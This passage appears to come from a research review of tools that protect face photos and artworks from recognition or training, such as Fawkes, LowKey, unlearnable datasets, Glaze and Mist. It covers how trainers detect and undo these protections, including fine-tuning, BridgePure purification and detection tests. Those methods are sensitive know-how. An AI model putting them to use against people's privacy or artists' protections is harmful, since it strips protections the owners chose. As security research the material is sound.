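Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey, two public tools for protecting photos of faces. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads. Both tools work somewhat differently from an unlearnable dataset. The recogniser in the main experiments uses a feature extractor, a network already trained to turn a face into a list of numbers. The recogniser compares the numbers for a new photo with those for the stored photos and returns the name attached to the closest match. Fawkes and LowKey alter the stored photos so that their numbers are far from those for the person's unaltered photos. The extractor does not learn from the protected photos, so the perturbation is an adversarial example rather than a shortcut learned in training.

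The experiments used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person protected all of their stored photos, and the recogniser then had to identify that person in unaltered photos. The researchers repeated this with 20 people. With an extractor called WebFace, the tools raised the error rate to between 55% and 77%, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

A trainer with access to the perturbation tools could undo the protection. The researchers ran the tools on photos of 265 people and fine-tuned the extractor to label the original and altered versions as the same person. The error rate for protected people outside that group was then no higher than for the average user. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, where the perturbation keeps changing in response to the model.

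The researchers also tested a trainer who knows nothing about the tools and switches to another extractor. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, had a substantial effect only on WebFace, the extractor it was designed against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on the extractor it targeted and also worked on several older ones. It failed on MagFace, a newer face-recognition model, and on a version of OpenAI's general image model CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on the fine-tuned CLIP.

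The paper presents these results as evidence that a trainer can simply wait for newer models, but the release dates don't fully support this. CLIP and LowKey both came out in January 2021 and MagFace in March 2021, all before Fawkes 1.0. Only the first version of Fawkes clearly predates the models that defeated it, and it already failed on older extractors. The results therefore show that the tools transfer poorly to models they were not designed for, whether older or newer.

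A separate experiment on ImageNet is better evidence about the effect of time. The researchers made adversarial examples against four networks available in 2015, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A ResNet-101 from the end of that year classified only 8% of them correctly, while a vision transformer from 2020 classified 57% correctly. Accuracy on clean images rose only from 76% to 83% over the same period. The improvement wasn't steady, since one network from 2019 classified only 26% of the adversarial examples correctly.

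Updating Fawkes did not help people who had used the old version. When half of a person's photos carried the first version's perturbation and half the second's, the error rate of the recogniser targeted by the second version fell from 100% to 6%. Even one unaltered photo online greatly weakened the protection, because the recogniser needs only one good match. A company could also use only photos from before such tools existed, some of which many people already have online.

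### Does the trainer have to give up accuracy?

One reply to the argument is that a more robust model may work less well for people who don't protect their photos. If few people do protect them, a company might not accept the worse performance.

The CLIP experiment shows a trade-off between accuracy on unaltered photos and resistance to the protection tools. After full fine-tuning on faces, CLIP recognised more than 95% of unaltered photos but lost most of its resistance. The researchers then took a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights. The resulting model recognised 92% of unaltered photos. Its error rate for people protected by LowKey was 16%, about twice its normal rate, so LowKey still had some effect.

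Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoid most of the loss in accuracy by using two models. Their system searches with MagFace first and uses the robust model only if MagFace finds no close match. This works because Fawkes and LowKey move the features of the stored photos away from those of all real faces, so MagFace finds no close match for an ordinary photo of a protected person. Fewer than 2% of searches for unprotected people needed the robust model, and overall accuracy was at least as good as MagFace's 96.6%.

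The same method does not directly apply to unlearnable datasets, because a trainer who builds a classifier from scratch on protected images has no undamaged model to use first. The accuracy this trainer loses depends on the countermeasure, ranging from about one point with some purifiers to nearly 20 points with strong JPEG compression on CIFAR-100.

### Can the trainer tell that the images are protected?

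A trainer needs to suspect that images are protected before choosing a countermeasure, but can wait for better models without suspecting anything. The alterations made by Fawkes and LowKey are easy to detect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small network on original and altered photos of 25 people, and it detected altered photos of 20 other people with 99.8% precision and recall.

However, half of those test photos were altered. Judging by the figures, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of ordinary photos. If only one photo in 1,000 were altered, about two out of three flagged photos would be ordinary. These errors hardly matter to a company that just discards flagged photos, but they would matter if the police treated those photos as suspicious. A detector can also miss photos altered by a tool it wasn't trained on. One trained on LowKey found only 43.9% of photos altered by Fawkes,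 although one trained on Fawkes worked well on LowKey.

A trainer can detect an unlearnable dataset without any examples of the protection. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, by Zhu, Yu and Gao, describes a method that relies on perturbations being easier to learn than photographs. The trainer fits a very simple model to the dataset, either a linear classifier or a two-layer network, and suspects protection if the model classifies more than 70% of the training images correctly.

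In a second test, the trainer subtracts half the brightness range from every colour value, trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted images, and tests it on unshifted images from the same collection. What a network learns about objects from shifted images carries over poorly to unshifted ones, but the shift doesn't change the small differences between colour values that make up a perturbation. The table shows the accuracy in each test, in per cent.

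| Images | Linear, CIFAR-10 | Two layers, CIFAR-10 | Shift, CIFAR-10 | Linear, CIFAR-100 | Two layers, CIFAR-100 | Shift, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.53 | 57.33 | 49.08 | 31.71 | 26.52 | 42.15 |
| EM, sample-wise | 99.99 | 99.77 | 97.85 | 99.37 | 83.94 | 100.0 |
| Error-maximising | 82.48 | 97.52 | 99.96 | 37.41 | 83.34 | 97.56 |
| REM | 78.49 | 99.41 | 99.10 | 40.25 | 89.94 | 97.84 |

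The two-layer network and the shift test detect every protected dataset in the table. The linear classifier misses two of them on CIFAR-100, and with the linear fits from *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, it would also pass error-maximising images as clean on CIFAR-10.

The linear test works on the simplest perturbations because a classifier can use the perturbation patterns themselves as its weights. Suppose each class has a fixed pattern that randomly adds or subtracts 8/255 at each of the 3,072 colour values. An image with the ship pattern then gets an extra 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3 points for "ship" and almost nothing extra for the other classes. When Zhu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. They also prove that such datasets are linearly separable with high probability if the images are large enough. For 50,000 images in ten classes,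 however, their formula gives a useful guarantee only when images have at least about 253,000 colour values, or roughly 290×290 pixels, so the evidence for CIFAR-10 comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

The 70% threshold is harder to justify on an unfamiliar dataset. Simple models also do well on easy tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, so a clean dataset could look suspicious.

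The test also gets weaker when only some of the images are protected. If 40% are protected and the network correctly classifies all of those and 49% of the rest, its accuracy is about 69%, just under the threshold. In the experiments, the shift test detected all five kinds of perturbation with 60% of the images protected but only two with 40%. A trainer with that many clean images doesn't lose much accuracy anyway. If one person protects only their own photos in a huge collection, those photos would barely affect the result of a test on the whole dataset.

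### Checking the result without clean images

A trainer who has detected the protection may still lack clean images on which to check that a countermeasure worked. Repeating the detection test after changing the images partly solves this problem. Zhu and colleagues applied the random crops, colour changes and greyscale conversions common in contrastive learning, a way of training without labels. The two-layer network then fitted 27.28% of the EM images, almost the same as the 27.41% for clean ones, so a simple network could no longer easily use the cue.

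They turned this into a countermeasure by combining the augmentations with noise designed to mislead an adversarially trained two-layer network, which takes less computation than adversarially training the full classifier. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 88.01% clean test accuracy on EM images, compared with 75.62% using the augmentations alone. It reached 79.28% on REM images, but only 61.19% on error-maximising ones. If the data passes the detection test, the trainer can therefore conclude that an easy cue has gone, but not how good the resulting classifier is.

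### How much the protector would have to change

The trainer can also use adversarial training, and theory gives some idea of what each side then needs. Tao and colleagues showed that the trainer is in a strong position if it is allowed to make changes as large as the protector's. Zhu and colleagues asked how much larger the protector's changes must be to make adversarial training fail.

They prove two sufficient conditions. Suppose that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can make the dataset linearly separable, and the trainer may change each colour value by up to $\eta$. Then a protector with a budget of $\epsilon+\eta$ can make a dataset that stays linearly separable whatever changes the trainer makes. Alternatively, a budget of four times the trainer's limit is enough, provided that

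$$e^{-d\eta^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2NC}$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values per image, $N$ the number of images and $C$ the number of classes.

The paper uses the fourfold rule to explain why adversarial training with a limit of 2/255 fails on CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of 8/255, but the rule's condition doesn't hold there. With 50,000 images in ten classes, it would require about 1.8 million colour values per image, or a picture of roughly 774×774 pixels. Still, the measured accuracy does change sharply near the limit the rule predicts. Accuracy on EM images was 10.13% with a trainer's limit of 2/255, 69.92% with 4/255 and 76.53% with 6/255. It then fell to 61.70% at 16/255, as adversarial training damaged more of the image content.

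Zhu and colleagues also give a minimum budget below which a dataset cannot become linearly separable, under certain assumptions about the classifier's loss. That budget isn't a minimum for protection in general, because REM images lower accuracy without ever becoming fully linearly separable.

The protector has to keep the image presentable, but the trainer can alter its copies more heavily because nobody needs to look at them. The trainer can therefore match the strength of any perturbation that people would accept, as long as the resulting loss of accuracy is tolerable.

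### Learning to undo a protection from examples

BridgePure avoids most of that loss by learning what a particular protection does. Wang and colleagues assume that the protector uses a public service and that the trainer has a few unprotected images of the same kind, such as photos a friend took at a party or pictures from before the owner started using protection. The trainer runs these through the service to get pairs of images that differ only in the perturbation.

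The trainer uses these pairs to train a diffusion bridge. Unlike an ordinary diffusion model, which starts from noise, a bridge turns one image into another, in this case a protected image $x'$ into its original. In training, the original is the state at time 0 and the protected version the state at time $T$, with noisy intermediate images $x_t$ in between. To purify a new image, the trainer starts at $x'$ and moves back towards time 0, following

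$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=f(x_t,t)-g(t)^2\Big(\tfrac12\,s(x_t,t,x')-h(x_t,t,x')\Big)$$

$f$ and $g$ set the drift and the amount of noise at each time, and $h$ is a known term that makes the forward process end at $x'$. Only $s$ has to be learned. It gives the direction in which an intermediate image becomes more likely, given the protected one. The trainer can also add a little randomness at each step. Because every step depends on $x'$, the purified image keeps fine detail that other diffusion purifiers tend to blur.

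The method needed surprisingly few pairs. The table gives clean test accuracy as a percentage, averaged over five runs. The faces come from 100 people in the WebFace collection.

| Images and perturbation | Protected | Purified, 500 pairs | Purified, 4,000 pairs | Never protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EM | 23.79 | 93.64 | 93.87 | 94.01 |
| CIFAR-10, OPS | 13.67 | 93.31 | 93.50 | 94.01 |
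| CIFAR-10, REM | 20.96 | 84.34 | 93.50 | 94.01 |
| CIFAR-10, TAP | 9.51 | 86.81 | 92.91 | 94.01 |
| CIFAR-100, TAP | 3.59 | 62.75 | 70.96 | 74.27 |
| ImageNet subset, TAP | 17.48 | 62.76 | 64.34 | 66.18 |
| Faces, EM | 1.72 | 87.80 | 87.60 | 87.84 |
| Faces, TAP | 3.24 | 82.48 | 87.46 | 87.84 |

With 500 pairs, BridgePure restored accuracy to within a percentage point of clean training for seven of the nine perturbations on CIFAR-10. TAP was the hardest to undo, perhaps because its perturbation depends closely on the underlying image. The face results are especially relevant to these methods' original purpose. Fowl and colleagues had cut recognition of protected people to 8%, half the rate with EM, by altering only those people's photos.

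Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 that training BridgePure on 500 pairs of clean and protected images helped more than adding 4,000 unprotected images to the training set. Clean images also help when a trainer mixes them with protected ones, but the pairs helped more because they show both versions of the same image.

The published accuracies are slightly higher than a trainer should expect in practice, because Wang and colleagues report the best of four settings for each perturbation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best setting differed between perturbations, so a trainer would need some clean, labelled images to choose one, though the images used for the pairs might work.

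The pairs have to come from the same protection, which is a more basic limit. LSP, for example, draws its class patterns at random. If a protector makes these patterns privately and keeps them secret, the trainer has no service to query but could still get pairs from leaked originals. Wang and colleagues suggest that services should check who owns an image before protecting it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest secret randomness for each user, so that a model trained on one person's perturbations fails on another's. They call designing such a method an open problem, and note that it would not stop a trainer who waits for better models.

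### Artists' tools

BridgePure also works against Glaze and Mist, which protect paintings from image generators. The generators they target first convert a picture into a compact internal representation. Glaze and Mist change a painting so that this representation resembles that of other images, rather than planting a shortcut to a class label. A generator fine-tuned on the changed paintings then learns the wrong style.

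Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on 20 paintings by one artist, who had agreed to the experiment. When the paintings were protected with Glaze or Mist, the generated pictures contained irregular or block-like patterns. The researchers then ran five or ten other paintings by the same artist through each tool and trained BridgePure on the pairs of original and protected images. Purifying the 20 protected paintings with BridgePure removed the patterns from the generated pictures. The researchers judged the results by eye and tested only one artist's work, so the experiment shows that the method can succeed but not how often it would.

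A trainer may not need pairs. Wang and colleagues cite *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by Hönig and colleagues, as evidence that general-purpose purification, such as adding noise to a picture and then upscaling it, already undermines the popular protection tools.

### What if the trainer doesn't bother?

A protector may be content to make its images more trouble to use than they are worth. Someone who scrapes millions of pictures might not look for perturbations at all. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang and colleagues find that researchers have tested most protections mainly against trainers like this, who adapt little or not at all.

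How much detection helps the trainer depends on what the protector wants. If the trainer has plenty of other frog images, the simplest response to a protected one is to discard it. An owner who only wanted to keep the picture out of training then benefits from detection, because it lets the trainer identify which images to discard.

Face recognition is different because the company wants to identify a particular person. It can discard that person's protected photos and still succeed with a single unprotected one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that a protection tool can leave people worse off if they upload photos they would otherwise have kept private.

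Undoing the protection can also take very little effort, as with JPEG compression. BridgePure takes more work, but a trainer who has built it for one popular service can reuse it on similar images from that service's other users.

### What a certificate guarantees

A mathematical guarantee would free the protector from having to guess the trainer's method. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, offer the first step towards one. They start from a surrogate that has learned from the protected images and has weights $\hat\theta$. They then bound the clean test accuracy $A$ of networks whose weights lie around it:

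$$\Pr\big[A(\theta)\le l\big]\ge q\quad\text{for}\quad \theta\sim\mathcal N(\hat\theta+v,\,\sigma^2 I),\ \ \lVert v\rVert\le\eta$$

The weights $\theta$ are the surrogate's weights shifted by any vector $v$ with an L2 norm of at most $\eta$, plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With probability at least $q$, a network with these weights has an accuracy of at most $l$.

To find $l$, the protector makes 1,000 noisy copies of the surrogate without any shift and measures their accuracy on clean images. The possible shift means that the protector has to look further up the ranking than $q$, at the quantile

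$$\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.25$ and $\eta=0.3$, this is 0.993, so the bound is close to the highest accuracy among the 1,000 copies. A larger shift soon requires more copies. At 99% confidence, 1,000 copies allow a shift of up to about 1.3 times $\sigma$, and even a million would allow only about 3.2 times.

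Wang and colleagues also design perturbations to lower the bound. These provably unlearnable examples (PUE) extend the EM objective by averaging the loss over noise $\epsilon$ in the surrogate's weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\ \min_{\delta}\ \mathbb E_{\epsilon}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta+\epsilon}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The aim is for networks near the surrogate to take the shortcut too. On CIFAR-10 with a shift of 0.3, the certified accuracy was 13.20% for PUE, 13.38% for OPS and 13.43% for class-wise EM. Wang and colleagues adjusted the published values for differences between the surrogates, so the values are more useful for comparing methods than as exact limits.

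The bound concerns random draws of the weights, not every network within that distance of the surrogate. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise of 0.25 in each one puts a typical draw at a distance of about 830 from the surrogate, while the certified shift is only 0.3. Training doesn't pick weights at random, and a good network can lie very close to the surrogate.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an EM-trained surrogate on 10,000 clean images while keeping its weights within an L2 distance of 2. Its accuracy rose from below 15% to nearly 60%, and it exceeded 85% when they fine-tuned on the test images to look for the best network in that region. With PUE, the corresponding accuracies were only 12.98% and 15.31%. This fine-tuning is mainly a way to explore the region around the surrogate, since a trainer with 10,000 clean images could simply train on those.

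The researchers also trained ten networks on PUE images from different random starting points, and argued that the certified set covers them because their weights were similar. A typical weight differed by about 0.01 between runs. Over 11 million weights, this gives a distance of about 33, which is far more than the certified shift but far less than the distance of a typical noisy draw. The trained networks are possible but extremely unlikely draws, so a statement that holds for 90% of draws is very weak evidence about them.

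The certificate is even less informative about a trainer who changes the images first. Class-wise EM and OPS both had certified accuracies of about 13%, but the orthogonal projection of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues largely undoes both. Their networks were outside the set the theorem describes, so this result doesn't contradict it.

In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues, including two of the certificate's developers, acknowledge that the certificate can greatly underestimate the accuracy a trainer could achieve. They also acknowledge that a protector cannot steer the trainer's network into the certified set. They prove a new guarantee in 2026, but it covers models that have gone through certified unlearning, not models trained on unlearnable datasets.

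No guarantee can hold against every trainer, because a trainer could ignore the protected images and download a network trained on clean ones. A useful guarantee would have to limit how much the protected images add to what the trainer could achieve without them, which the certificate does not measure.
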